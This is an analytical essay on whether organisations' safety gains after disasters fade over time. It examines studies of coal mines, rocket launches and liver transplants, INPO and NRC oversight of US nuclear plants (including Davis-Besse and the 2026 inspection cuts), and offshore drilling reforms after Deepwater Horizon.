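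Madsen and Desai estimated these percentages from how strongly past launches predicted the outcome of later ones, and how much that influence shrank with time. They did not test engineers' knowledge directly. If an organisation loses the same share of its knowledge each year, the fraction left after n years is 0.89ⁿ for failures and 0.34ⁿ for successes. About half the knowledge gained from a failure would then remain after six years and nearly a third after ten, while half the knowledge gained from a success would be gone in eight months.

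The 34% figure for successes means little on its own. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) reports little significant learning from success, so the 34% is a share of an effect the researchers could barely detect. The figure for failures comes from an industry where failures were frequent and hard to hide. About one launch in eleven failed, or nine a year worldwide, so launch organisations were regularly reminded of what could go wrong.

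### Could chance produce the same pattern?

A year with a fatal accident is usually an unlucky one, so the next year will usually be better even if nobody changes anything. This effect, called regression to the mean, can make it look as if the accident led people to take more care, but it does not easily explain why safety would later appear to get worse again.

Suppose a mine's risk of a fatal accident is 1 in 250 every year, whether or not it has recently had one. Now suppose instead that mines go through bad spells, perhaps because of weak rock or a poor manager, and spend a fifth of their years at a risk of 1 in 100 and the rest at 1 in 400. The average is still 1 in 250, but half of all accidents happen during bad spells. If those spells continue into the next year, the risk after an accident is about 1 in 160, and it falls to 1 in 250 as they end. Madsen found that the risk after an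 accident started well below normal and climbed back to it, which neither bad luck nor bad spells would produce.

Studying only cases that had a second accident can make risk seem to rise with time since the first, even when it is constant. Among mines with constant risk that had a second death within five years of the first, the second deaths will fall about evenly across the five years. A fifth of the mines will have theirs in the first year, a quarter of the remainder in the second, then a third, then a half, and in the fifth year all that are left. The risk therefore seems to climb from 20% to 100%. Histories of repeated disasters are open to this bias. People compare Challenger with Columbia, for example, only because there was a second accident. Madsen's data don't have this bias, since most of his mines had no deaths.

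Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, found a related flaw in a method that many researchers have used. It can make random results look as if an organisation learns from failure and grows complacent with success. The method predicts whether an attempt will fail from the organisation's running totals of past successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder tested it on simulated data, in which each of 1,000 attempts had a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier results. Between one failure and the next, the total of failures stays the same while successes accumulate, and each such run ends in a failure. A line fitted to the run therefore slopes upwards, as if each success made failure more likely. The estimated risk then drops after each failure, as if the failure had reduced it. In one example, each past failure seemed to lower the chance of another by three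 percentage points, which is more than the entire risk.

When applied to real records of 41,704 liver transplants at 99 American centres, the method indicated that centres learned from patients' deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as the one it produced from random data. A sounder test, which looked only at the previous operation, showed no such learning. If a patient had died within a day, the next patient at the same centre was about 70% more likely to die, though this estimate is imprecise. Bad spells at a centre might explain the link. Such deaths follow about 1% of transplants, so they may be weak evidence of how people react to a disaster.

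Bennett and Snyder list Madsen and Desai's rocket study among those that use a similar method, but add that their simulations do not refute such studies, because extra controls or adjustments can reduce the problem. Madsen and Desai made one adjustment by letting the influence of old launches shrink, but the 89% figure still needs confirmation from a method without the flaw. The journal gave the critique a prize in 2026, and the committee wrote in *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* that the flaw shaped the conclusions of an entire literature.

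A further safeguard is to look at the years before an accident as well as after it. Gowrisankaran and colleagues did this for surface coal mines, which had 151 deaths in their data. The death rate at the same mine was 0.28 per million hours below normal in the year before a death, 0.29 below normal in the year after, and back to normal the following year. The death can't have caused the earlier dip, so the later one may not show that mines learned from the death and forgot within two years. The same check matters for Madsen's 85%, because repeat accidents at one mine are so rare.

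Temporary closures can also be mistaken for greater caution. A mine that shuts for several months after a death cannot have another in that time, so its accidents per calendar year will fall even if the miners are no more careful when they return. Gowrisankaran and colleagues avoided this problem by using accident rates per hour worked.

### The speeds compared

The table compares the main estimates. The half-lives in the last two rows are based on the assumption that an organisation loses the same share of its knowledge every year.

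| Source | Event | Early effect | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYU on Madsen | Death at the same mine | Fatal accidents 85% less likely for two years | Gone after about five years |
| BYU on Madsen | Minor accident at the same mine | Fatal accidents 7% less likely for one year | Gone after one year |
| BYU on Madsen | Death at another US mine | Fatal accidents 2.5–3% less likely | Stronger after three or four years, then tapers off |
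| Gowrisankaran and colleagues | Disaster at another mine in the state | 18% fewer lesser accidents in the second year | No significant effect after two years |
| Gowrisankaran and colleagues | Death at the same mine | 170 extra inspection hours per quarter in the first year | 67 extra hours in the second year |
| Haunschild and colleagues | Serious drug error | More testing, fewer patents | Weakens over time |
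| strategy+business on Madsen and Desai | Failed launch | 89% of knowledge left after one year | Half left after about six years |
| strategy+business on Madsen and Desai | Successful launch | 34% of knowledge left after one year | Half left after about eight months |

These figures do not all measure the same thing, so they cannot be averaged. At the rate found for failed launches, an organisation would still have about 56% of its knowledge after five years, by which time a coal mine was as dangerous as before the accident. Launch organisations may retain knowledge better than mines, perhaps because they investigate failures more thoroughly and keep better records. But a mine's accident rate could also return to normal while its managers still knew what had gone wrong, if they had stopped acting on it.

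Severity seems to matter. In Madsen's data, minor accidents had a small effect that lasted a year, while fatal ones had a large effect that lasted several years. Gowrisankaran and colleagues found that a disaster at a neighbouring mine changed a mine's behaviour more than a death at the mine itself. Fear of public outrage explains this better than learning from direct experience does. Gowrisankaran and colleagues think outrage meant that future accidents would have worse consequences for mines near a disaster, and Google searches for "mining accident" rose most in the states where the disasters had happened.

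An improvement can also be narrower than it appears. *Driven to Distraction*, a study of American natural gas pipeline operators from 2002 to 2012, found that after a failure caused by human error, operators had fewer failures of that kind but more from other causes. Its proposed explanation is that the first failure drew attention away from other hazards. A researcher who counted only human errors would have seen an improvement. When attention spread out again, the same researcher might have seen the improvement fade, even if overall safety had not changed.

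### From a mine to an industry body

These studies all follow mines, companies or launch organisations, not an inspection body like INPO. Such a body might make the effect of an accident wear off more slowly at each plant it visits, or the effect might wear off within the body itself.

Gowrisankaran and colleagues compared mines near a disaster with mines elsewhere in the same quarter, so their estimate also leaves out lessons and other improvements that reached every mine at once. Such improvements can be very large. The death rate among American coal miners is now about 4% of its 1900 level, and Congress passed major mine safety laws in 1952, 1969 and 1977, each after a disaster that had killed dozens of miners or more. Better technology surely explains some of the decline, and the mine safety law of 2006 had no measurable effect on severe accidents. Still, the effect of a disaster on nearby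 mines could fade within five years while the industry as a whole kept getting safer.

Coal mining also has a legal minimum that does not depend on anyone's memory. Federal inspectors must visit every underground mine at least four times a year. The decline at the mines was therefore in the effort they made above that minimum. An industry that relied only on its own rules would have less to stop the decline.

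Coal companies were also reminded often, with about 39 fatal accidents a year, whereas nuclear operators and offshore drillers may go decades between disasters. Longer gaps could make the effect of an accident fade more completely. But a disaster that threatens a whole industry may leave a deeper impression than a death at a single mine. Desai points out that older airlines, which have more experience of failure, have fewer accidents. That may show that lessons accumulate over decades, or only that airlines with bad records went out of business.

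Taken literally, the estimates imply very different durations for the effect of a founding accident. If the effect of Three Mile Island had faded as quickly as the effect of accidents in the mines Madsen studied, it would have disappeared by about 1984. At the rate estimated for failed rocket launches, nearly a third of it would have remained in 1989 and about a tenth in 1999.

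## Has self-regulation in US nuclear power weakened since Three Mile Island?

INPO was still gaining influence over its members in 1984, five years after Three Mile Island, by which time the effect of a death on a coal mine would have worn off. Its best-known act of discipline came in 1988. If INPO has weakened, it did so later, and the evidence from that period is mixed. Corrosion damaged a reactor in Ohio for years before anyone stopped it, but the national count of accident precursors has since fallen to its lowest level on record. In 2026 the NRC decided to cut its own inspections by more than a third, citing the industry's good performance.

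### How INPO works

INPO's main tool is the plant evaluation. For most of its history, a team of INPO staff and people on loan from other utilities has visited each plant about every two years for around two weeks. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies, follow maintenance crews and read the plant's records of past faults. People who run a similar plant can recognise a shortcut that a government inspector might miss, and they take good ideas home. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive vice president put its staff at 300, with about 60 more people on loan from the industry.

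When a team finds a gap between a plant's practice and INPO's standards, it describes the gap and its causes in writing, and INPO works with the plant to close it. INPO also sends its members reports on events at other plants, with recommendations. The industry had no reliable way to do this before Three Mile Island.

Each evaluation produces a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO does not publish the grade, but it presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in person. Once a year the heads of all the nuclear utilities meet in a closed session and learn whose plants did well or badly. An executive with a bad grade sits among people whose own companies would suffer if that plant had an accident. INPO keeps its findings secret because operators would be less frank with a team whose report might end up in a newspaper. The public therefore has to take INPO's strictness largely on trust,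 and INPO's board is made up of utility chief executives.

Insurance gives utilities a financial reason to earn good grades from INPO. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities own, covers damage to plants and the cost of long shutdowns. It requires its policyholders to belong to INPO, and a poor grade can raise their premiums. NRC rules require every plant to carry property insurance, so expulsion from INPO would put a utility's right to operate at risk. Because NEIL is a mutual insurer, its members also share the cost of one another's accidents.

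The NRC backs all this with its power to close a plant. It also relies on INPO directly in one area, the training of plant staff. Every six years, a five-person panel decides whether to renew the accreditation of a utility's training programmes. Three of the panel's members come from outside the nuclear utilities, and the NRC checks each year that the process meets the agency's training rule. Executives from the two bodies hold an annual public meeting, followed by a closed session on INPO's confidential information, according to the NRC's notice *2026 Annual Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)/ U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

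*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, considers INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO's reputation is strong enough that the presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon proposed a similar body for offshore drilling.

### Why the utilities complied

The standard account of INPO's early success is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. Utilities believed that another accident at any US plant could end nuclear power nationwide, so each company's future depended on the worst operator among them. They could also teach one another how to run reactors without losing customers, because most were regional monopolies at the time.

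Fear alone would not have been enough, because a company that fears an accident at another company's plant may still want to save money at its own. In Rees's account, INPO dealt with this by making safety a matter of professional standing. Many of the people who built INPO had served in the US Navy's nuclear programme and brought its exacting habits with them. They gave plant managers a shared idea of good work and made chief executives' performance visible to their peers.

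Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows both the strength and the limits of this method. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had not fixed the problems. In March 1987 the NRC ordered a shutdown after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early in 1988, INPO's president sent the company's directors a scathing assessment of its management, and its two most senior executives soon left. Peer pressure succeeded only after the government had closed the plant and the company needed its critics' approval to reopen.

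INPO was therefore at its most forceful about nine years after Three Mile Island, which is hard to reconcile with memory fading rapidly. But Rees was writing only 15 years after the accident, and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had renewed the industry's fear. His explanation also suggests that INPO might weaken if companies stopped believing that they shared a fate, or if the NRC stopped being a credible threat.

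### Davis-Besse

The operators of Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant near Toledo, had more reason than most to be careful. In September 1977 a relief valve there stuck open, much as one did at Three Mile Island 18 months later. In June 1985 the plant temporarily lost all the water that feeds its steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor. In March 2002 workers found that corrosion had reached the thin liner of the reactor's lid.

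The water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. At Davis-Besse, water leaked through cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor's 6-inch-thick steel lid. The acid ate a cavity the size of a pineapple through the lid, down to a stainless steel liner less than a third of an inch thick. The liner was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, and it had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted.

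GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by Congress's audit office, concluded that the corrosion had probably been under way for several years. NRC inspectors based at the plant knew that boric acid had built up on the lid and clogged air monitors. They did not realise what these signs could mean, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have understood. The NRC had known for several years that cracking and corrosion could affect such plants, but had not treated either as urgent.

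In 2001, after another plant found cracked tubes, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year or explain why they did not need to. Inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until a refuelling stop planned for the end of March 2002. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant, then compromised on a mid-February shutdown. It relied on a risk estimate that the GAO's consultants judged badly flawed. The estimate was too low but still exceeded the risk the NRC normally accepts.

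The NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer throughout the years of corrosion. Because of this rating, the NRC did fewer inspections and asked fewer questions, which made it less likely that anyone would discover the rating was wrong.

INPO's teams had also visited the plant. INPO does not publish its evaluations, so outsiders cannot readily establish what it had told FirstEnergy before 2002. But the corrosion reached the liner, so either INPO's experienced peer reviewers missed or excused the warning signs, or they saw trouble and failed to get it fixed. INPO later told its members that people at every level of the plant had moved from upholding high standards to justifying minimum ones, and it blamed an excessive focus on short-term production.

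Davis-Besse is close to a clear case of forgetting, because the NRC had warned every operator of this type of reactor about boric acid corrosion in 1988. But it was one of just over 100 US reactors, so it does not show that the whole industry had relaxed. It had also been in serious trouble in 1985, when Three Mile Island was a recent memory, so its managers may never have met the standard they supposedly slipped from. INPO's diagnosis fits production pressure at least as well as fading memory, since the electricity market was opening to competition during the same years.

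### Other signs of complacency

The NRC had lost some of its own capacity to learn by then. After Three Mile Island it created an Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data, whose staff studied reports from all the plants for patterns that nobody at a single plant could see. The NRC abolished the office in 1999 and divided its duties among other departments. The precursor programme survived, so the NRC still studied operating experience, but it no longer had a separate office for it. The corrosion at Davis-Besse was probably under way before the office closed, but analysts who did only this work might have been more likely to connect the clogged monitors with the 1988 warning.

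The NRC was also slow to learn from Davis-Besse. Two years after the corrosion was discovered, it had carried out fewer than half of the changes it had planned in response, according to the GAO. The NRC and the GAO had both identified some of the underlying weaknesses in the NRC's programmes before the discovery, and those weaknesses persisted.

Some of the industry's leaders thought the problem went well beyond Ohio. Hajimu Maeda was then chairman of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which the industry founded after Chernobyl to do internationally what INPO does at home. Speaking to WANO's members in Berlin in October 2003, he described overconfidence and a loss of interest in learning from others as a disease that could destroy an organisation from within, and linked them to cost-cutting in newly competitive electricity markets. Ellis later made a similar appeal for constant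 vigilance at INPO. Such speeches are ambiguous evidence. Leaders who warn of complacency may have seen it in their inspection results, but such warnings are also part of their job, and a truly complacent industry might not invite them.

A more recent audit found smaller lapses in how the NRC handles operating experience. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Operating Experience* examined emergency diesel generators, which power a plant's safety equipment when the electricity grid fails. The auditors found that NRC inspectors used past experience effectively when examining the generators, but that the guidance for the wider programme was out of date and the NRC had no process for assessing whether the programme worked. In July 2026 the NRC reported that it had finished updating the membership of its expert group on the generators.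 The auditors kept the related recommendation open because they had seen no proof that the experts knew they were members and had found none of the group's analysis where the NRC was supposed to store it.

INPO now tracks data from every plant continuously and assigns each plant to one of four levels of attention. Place told Gallier that just under 70% of plants are at the lowest level and that INPO wants 90% there by 2030. INPO could meet that target because plants became safer or because it classified them more leniently. In 2020 it also set out to halve, within ten years, the number of events it regards as forerunners of more serious ones, and Place reports that the industry has beaten its target every year. That would be strong evidence that self-regulation has not weakened, but outsiders cannot inspect the figures.

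### The precursor record

Hunter reports that the NRC's public, nationwide count of precursors was 74 from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Reactor closures explain little of the decline. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, found that the annual number of precursors had fallen by about 60% since 2000, while the number of reactors had fallen by only nine. If self-regulation had decayed badly from the 1990s onwards, and nothing else had changed, the count should have risen.

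Most of the improvement happened well in the past. Hunter found no significant trend over the latest ten years in either the number of precursors or the total risk they represented. Precursors did decline at boiling-water reactors, which make up about a third of the fleet. The lack of an overall trend is only limited reassurance, because there were just 74 events. Precursors would have to rise by more than 60%, from about 28 in the first five years to 46 in the last five, to stand out clearly from chance, so the test could easily miss a smaller deterioration.

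Emergency diesel generators are the main exception to the good news. They figured in 16 precursors between 2022 and 2024, which equals the programme's highest three-year total, from 1990 to 1992. The country had about 110 reactors then and has about 95 now, so the rate per reactor is higher. Six of the ten precursors in 2024 involved a generator or, in one case, the ventilation of the room that housed it. The two events that dominate the decade's total risk both began when a plant lost outside power, which is when it needs its generators.

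The record is less alarming on closer inspection. One failed part at the Susquehanna plant in 2024 counts twice because it affected two reactors, and so does a single failure at Sequoyah in 2023. The 16 precursors therefore came from at most 14 separate failures. Hunter tested for a ten-year trend in generator precursors and found nothing significant. A search through dozens of equipment types and time periods will also turn up a record somewhere by chance.

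The number of precursors may be partly luck, but when inspectors traced them to a failing at the plant, the usual causes were inadequate procedures and ineffective systems for correcting known faults. These are organisational failures, the kind one would expect to see first if know-how were being lost. Similar faults appeared in 2025. The NRC gave extra scrutiny to Hope Creek in New Jersey, where staff had not properly identified and corrected a leak of water into a generator's lubricating oil, and to a reactor at South Texas with inadequate maintenance instructions, according to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). But only five reactors needed extra scrutiny that year, and none fell into the three worst categories.

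### Who or what kept the plants safe?

A good safety record does not prove that INPO produced it. The NRC inspected the same plants in the same years, and every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. Other explanations for the record would also lead to different predictions about the future.

One is that safety pays. An emergency shutdown costs about $10 million even in a simple case, Place told Camacho, and a plant that runs without interruption earns more. Camacho also cites 1998 modelling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. If safe plants are more profitable, utilities have a reason to maintain them well even as memory of the 1979 accident fades.

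Catherine Hausman tested part of this idea in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). When several states opened their electricity markets to competition around 2000, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies whose revenue depended on the market price of power. Critics expected the new owners to skimp on safety. Hausman compared reactors before and after their sale with reactors that were not sold, using measures such as unplanned events, fires and workers' radiation doses. Safety did not worsen at the sold reactors, and it improved on some measures, even as they produced more electricity.

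This is the best evidence against the view that commercial pressure steadily reduces safety, and it makes Maeda's diagnosis look too simple, at least for the United States. But the comparison cancels out anything that affected both groups of reactors equally, including INPO, so it cannot show whether INPO was getting stronger or weaker. The buyers were often large companies that already ran many reactors, and their experience may have mattered more than their incentives. The measures also reflect everyday operation better than readiness for a rare disaster.

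Plant owners have a stronger financial incentive to maintain some equipment than the rest. A faulty pump that shuts down a reactor costs money that day, but a faulty emergency generator costs nothing until the grid fails, and Davis-Besse could sell electricity while its reactor lid corroded. If profit were the main reason for safety improvements, emergency shutdowns should have become rarer while standby equipment improved less. The national figures roughly fit this pattern. Shutdowns since 2020 have run at about half their rate in the first years of the century, while generator precursors have equalled their record. The generator count is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that inspectors are hardest to replace in checking standby equipment.

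Better equipment explains more of the record. King attributes much of the fall in serious inspection findings to modifications that made any given failure less dangerous. Plants have removed weak points where one fault could cause a shutdown, and added backup equipment. Some of this backup equipment came after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, when the NRC required plants to prepare for a long loss of power. Such changes do not fade, but they make it harder to use precursors as a measure of care. A careless repair that might have counted as a precursor in 1995 could fall below the threshold today, so staff could be making more mistakes even if the count stayed level.

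Better analysis has also allowed some relaxation without obvious harm. The NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* lists 65 requests, each covering one reactor, that the agency had approved by September 2025. The approvals let plants keep certain equipment out of service for longer, up to 30 days, when a live calculation shows the risk is acceptable. Hunter found no sign that changes of this kind had together raised the risk.

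The industry has also had reminders of disaster. Chernobyl came seven years after Three Mile Island, and Fukushima came nine years after Davis-Besse. American and Canadian nuclear executives toured the wrecked Japanese plant as recently as 2022. The longest gap ran from Chernobyl in April 1986 to the discovery at Davis-Besse in March 2002, and the corrosion developed towards the end of it. The long gap may have weakened self-regulation, but competition arrived in the same period, and the two effects cannot be separated from one case. By December 2026, the gap since Fukushima was almost as long.

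### The regulator steps back

The NRC has now changed the conditions under which INPO built its record by cutting its own inspections. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to find ways to make its inspections more efficient. In May 2025, President Trump ordered it, in Executive Order 14300, to cut unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks. That July, the NRC began inspecting the minimum permitted number of items at each plant. On March 25, 2026, it adopted much larger changes, which together reduce its routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) calculates that security inspections fall by about half. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*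 (2026) reports that by 2028 plant operators will also lead the mock attacks that test their own guards, while the NRC observes.

The White House wants to quadruple nuclear power by 2050 and would probably have pressed the NRC to move faster whatever the safety record, so fading memory was not the direct cause of the changes. But the NRC justified them as a recognition of 25 years of safe operation. In King's paper, NRC staff set out the figures given below.

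| Measure | Period compared | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Precursors per year | 2000 to 2024 | Down about 60% |
| Emergency shutdowns per year | First five years from 2000, and since 2020 | Down about half |
| Inspection findings above the lowest level of concern | 2000–2014 and 2015–2024 | Down about 70% |
| Plant performance indicators above the lowest level of concern | 2000–2014 and 2015–2024 | Down 86% |
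| Routine inspection hours per site | 2000 and before the cuts | Down 7% |

This is a better case than an absence of accidents, and the staff also looked at what each inspection had found. Some of the cuts remove duplication, such as separate procedures that sent inspectors to look for flood damage in the same rooms. Two resident inspectors will remain at every plant. A good part of the programme is justified if each relaxation is judged by the evidence behind it.

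However, the improvement happened while inspection hours stayed almost constant, so the figures cannot show how plants will perform with far fewer inspections. King acknowledges that the NRC cannot tell from the trends exactly how many hours it needs. The performance indicators that plants report are part of the evidence for the cuts, yet the NRC is abolishing its separate procedure for checking them and moving parts of that procedure elsewhere.

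As at Davis-Besse, the NRC is reducing scrutiny in response to a good record, this time across the whole country. It will spend less time reviewing boric acid corrosion, citing survey results and industry performance. Annual hours for engineering inspections, which look for hidden design flaws, will fall from 280 to 175 per site. The commissioners had ordered a study of whether the existing engineering inspections worked, due after January 2027. Staff asked to suspend that study and instead review the new inspections after two years.

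The NRC also missed its targets for finishing routine inspections and publishing reports because of a government shutdown in late 2025, according to *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026). Aird expects the shutdown's effects to pass. Aird also reports that seven of the NRC's offices at plants were less than 90% staffed that year. The NRC had suspended some of its yearly reviews of its own performance because, it said, the ADVANCE Act required similar work.

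Any harm from the cuts would take time to appear. The precursor figures behind the decision stop at 2024, and the NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June, almost three months after the vote. The recent average is about seven precursors a year. At that rate, it would take about three years to have an even chance of distinguishing a 50% increase from the previous decade's figures, and a 20% increase might never be distinguishable. Fewer inspections could also mean that fewer precursors are found, but this effect should be modest because nine of the ten precursors in 2024 began with reports that plants had to file. Only one, a generator failure at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, came from an inspection finding with no such report.

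INPO could make up for some of the lost scrutiny. Place told Gallier that INPO's strategy had not changed much since the 2025 order, and that many of those it works with wanted it to emphasise its role more. But the NRC and INPO now rely on each other in a way that could weaken both. Camacho reports that Nieh has defended fewer government inspections by pointing to the industry's safety culture. If Rees was right, utilities built that culture partly because the NRC was watching. Chief executives have less reason to listen to INPO if they can ignore it without attracting the NRC's attention.

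Two inspectors also catch far more faults when they judge independently. Suppose that INPO and the NRC each miss one serious fault in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. If the NRC looks only where INPO has already raised a concern, both will miss one in ten. Both missed the problem at Davis-Besse even when the NRC was inspecting more.

The biggest gap in self-regulation may open among companies that did not go through Three Mile Island. Dozens of firms, many of them founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor. Nine companies are taking part in a federal pilot programme for such designs, but only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers when Camacho wrote in April 2026. Others may follow. INPO had 11 reactor vendors in the programme and confidentiality agreements with seven more, and many of the newcomers are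 years away from generating electricity. Those that seek a licence under the NRC's two main sets of licensing rules will have to meet its training rule, which gives INPO a way to involve them. Reactors that the Department of Energy authorises under the pilot do not go through the NRC in the same way, and INPO has not yet decided how to deal with them.

An accident at one of these companies could still damage every established utility, but the newcomers have not accepted the discipline that the utilities impose on one another. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, told Camacho that it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework without knowing what oversight the NRC would create for small commercial reactors.

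## Did offshore drilling forget, before and after Deepwater Horizon?

The oil industry had let the lessons of an earlier disaster lapse before Deepwater Horizon. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, companies promised to fund better cleanup methods, but little had changed when the Deepwater Horizon exploded in 2010. The record since then is more mixed. The main reforms have lasted for 16 years, largely because they are law, and they have changed more with elections than with the passage of time. The industry's own safety body never gained powers like INPO's, so it had fewer powers to lose.

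### Complacency before 2010

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 people. More than four million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which President Obama created the next month, traced the blowout to mistakes by BP, the rig's operator Transocean and the cementing contractor Halliburton. It also blamed complacency in business and government, saying companies had "succumbed to a false sense of security" because deepwater oil was very profitable and there had been no major crisis.

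The Gulf had not had a major spill since the Ixtoc blowout of 1979, but smaller warnings were frequent. The Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* lists 79 losses of well control, meaning uncontrolled flows of oil or gas underground or at the surface, in American waters of the Gulf from 1996 to 2009. That is about one every two months. They did not become steadily more frequent, with 43 in the first seven years and 36 in the next seven. The last three years had 21, about twice as many as the three before, but a short period picked because it looks worrying is weak evidence of a trend. The list also omits the number of wells drilled each year, so it cannot show whether the rate per well was rising.

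Precautions did not keep pace with the hazard. As companies moved into deeper water, the budget of their regulator, the Minerals Management Service, stayed flat or fell for 20 years. The government also relied on companies to follow RP 75, a voluntary safety standard from 1993 by the American Petroleum Institute (API). Officials under several administrations tried to make such safety systems compulsory, and API led the resistance.

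Forgetting does not explain why companies had not fully adopted RP 75. Many of them already worked under similar systems in the North Sea and Canada, so they knew how to run one. There is also no sign that they had once complied fully and then slipped.

BP also had accidents of its own to learn from. After three incidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, its chief executive told staff that the company would learn the lessons. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found that BP had not made the necessary changes worldwide. BP had set out to cut the refinery's budget by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% in 2005. Yet BP reported that its injury and spill rates had fallen by about 75% since 1999. Its managers measured and rewarded efforts to prevent injuries to workers, but gave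 much less attention to the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions.

The Commission identified nine decisions that increased the risk at Macondo. All nine had safer alternatives, and seven saved time. Halliburton's managers let the cementing go ahead although the cement had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. Eight months earlier, another well that Halliburton had cemented, off Australia, had blown out and leaked for two and a half months. These companies had recent information and failed to act on it or share it, which suggests production pressure and poor communication more than fading memory.

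The clearest case of forgetting is in cleaning up spilled oil. After the *Exxon Valdez*, the industry promised substantial funds for clean-up research through bodies such as the new Marine Spill Response Corporation. The Commission concluded that the industry soon forgot these commitments "as memories dimmed". Twenty-one years later, crews in the Gulf fought the oil with the same floating barriers, dispersants and skimmers, to limited effect.

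Exxon kept its main reform. It introduced a company-wide safety system in 1992, and its chief executive told the Commission in 2010 that the system still guided more than 80,000 employees. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that a firm can retain the lessons of its own accident while the rest of the industry loses interest.

### What the accident changed

Once RP 75 became compulsory in October 2010, every offshore operator had to run a documented safety and environmental management system, and a later rule required accredited outside auditors to check it. The National Academies call this potentially the most significant safety reform to follow the disaster. One of their committees had recommended in 2012 that companies use trained auditors from elsewhere in their organisation, because managers would be more likely to act on the findings. The government chose outsiders, presumably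 because the public would trust them more.

The old regulator had both leased the seabed to oil companies and policed their safety. The Commission thought that demands for lease revenue and quick permits had made safety a secondary concern. By October 2011 the Interior Department had divided the agency's work among three bodies. One collected revenue, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) regulated safety.

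Four of the largest oil companies also founded the Marine Well Containment Company in July 2010, with $1 billion to build equipment that could capture oil from a blown-out well. The Commission feared that the company would become another Marine Spill Response Corporation, short of money and new ideas. That does not seem to have happened. According to the National Academies, the company and a similar group called HWCG can now cap wells at pressures of up to 20,000 pounds per square inch. To get a drilling permit, an operator must show that it can respond to a blowout, and the regulator treats membership of such a group as evidence that it can. Companies therefore have a reason to maintain the equipment even if their managers forget the disaster.

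Congress never adopted several of the other proposals, so their absence today is not evidence that memory of the disaster has faded. It has not given offshore workers who report dangers the stronger legal protection that investigators recommended, or funded the regulators from lease revenue. An attempt to raise the $75 million cap on a company's liability for spill damages stalled within months, after smaller operators said they could not afford the insurance.

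### Why the Center for Offshore Safety is not an offshore INPO

The Commission wanted the oil industry to create a safety institute modelled partly on INPO and insisted that it be separate from API. API writes the industry's technical standards and is also its main lobbyist. An industry representative told the Commission that API's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could already meet. The government often copies these standards into its regulations, so weak standards could also weaken the regulations. API had also opposed changes to incident reporting that would have helped identify hazards.

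In 2016, a National Academies committee repeated the call for an independent body and recommended requiring companies to join the Center for Offshore Safety before operating. The industry adopted neither recommendation. The table compares the Center with INPO and the Commission's proposal.

| | INPO | The Commission's proposal | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Every US nuclear utility | Voluntary at first, with the option of making it compulsory | Companies that account for about 60% of production |
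| Link to the industry's lobby | Separate body | Separate body | Part of API's technical side |
| Checks on members | Inspections by its own teams | Audits by its own staff and experts on loan | Sets up the process for accrediting outside auditors |
| Pressure on weak performers | Grades, peer pressure, insurance costs and referral to the NRC | Rewards, sanctions and reports to boards and insurers | Shared data and guidance, with no forum for chief executives to press one another |

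The American Petroleum Institute (API) disputes that its two roles conflict. In its *Q&A* (2020), it notes that government agencies and academics can help write its standards, and argues that regulators endorse the quality of those standards by adopting them. But a regulator short of expertise may adopt a standard because it has nothing better.

The National Academies are less critical of the Center's ties to API than the Commission was. API keeps its technical work separate from its lobbying, and the Center has saved money by using API's existing administration. INPO is not independent of its industry either, since utility executives sit on its board. The more important difference may be that INPO can put pressure on a chief executive whose plant performs badly, and the Center cannot.

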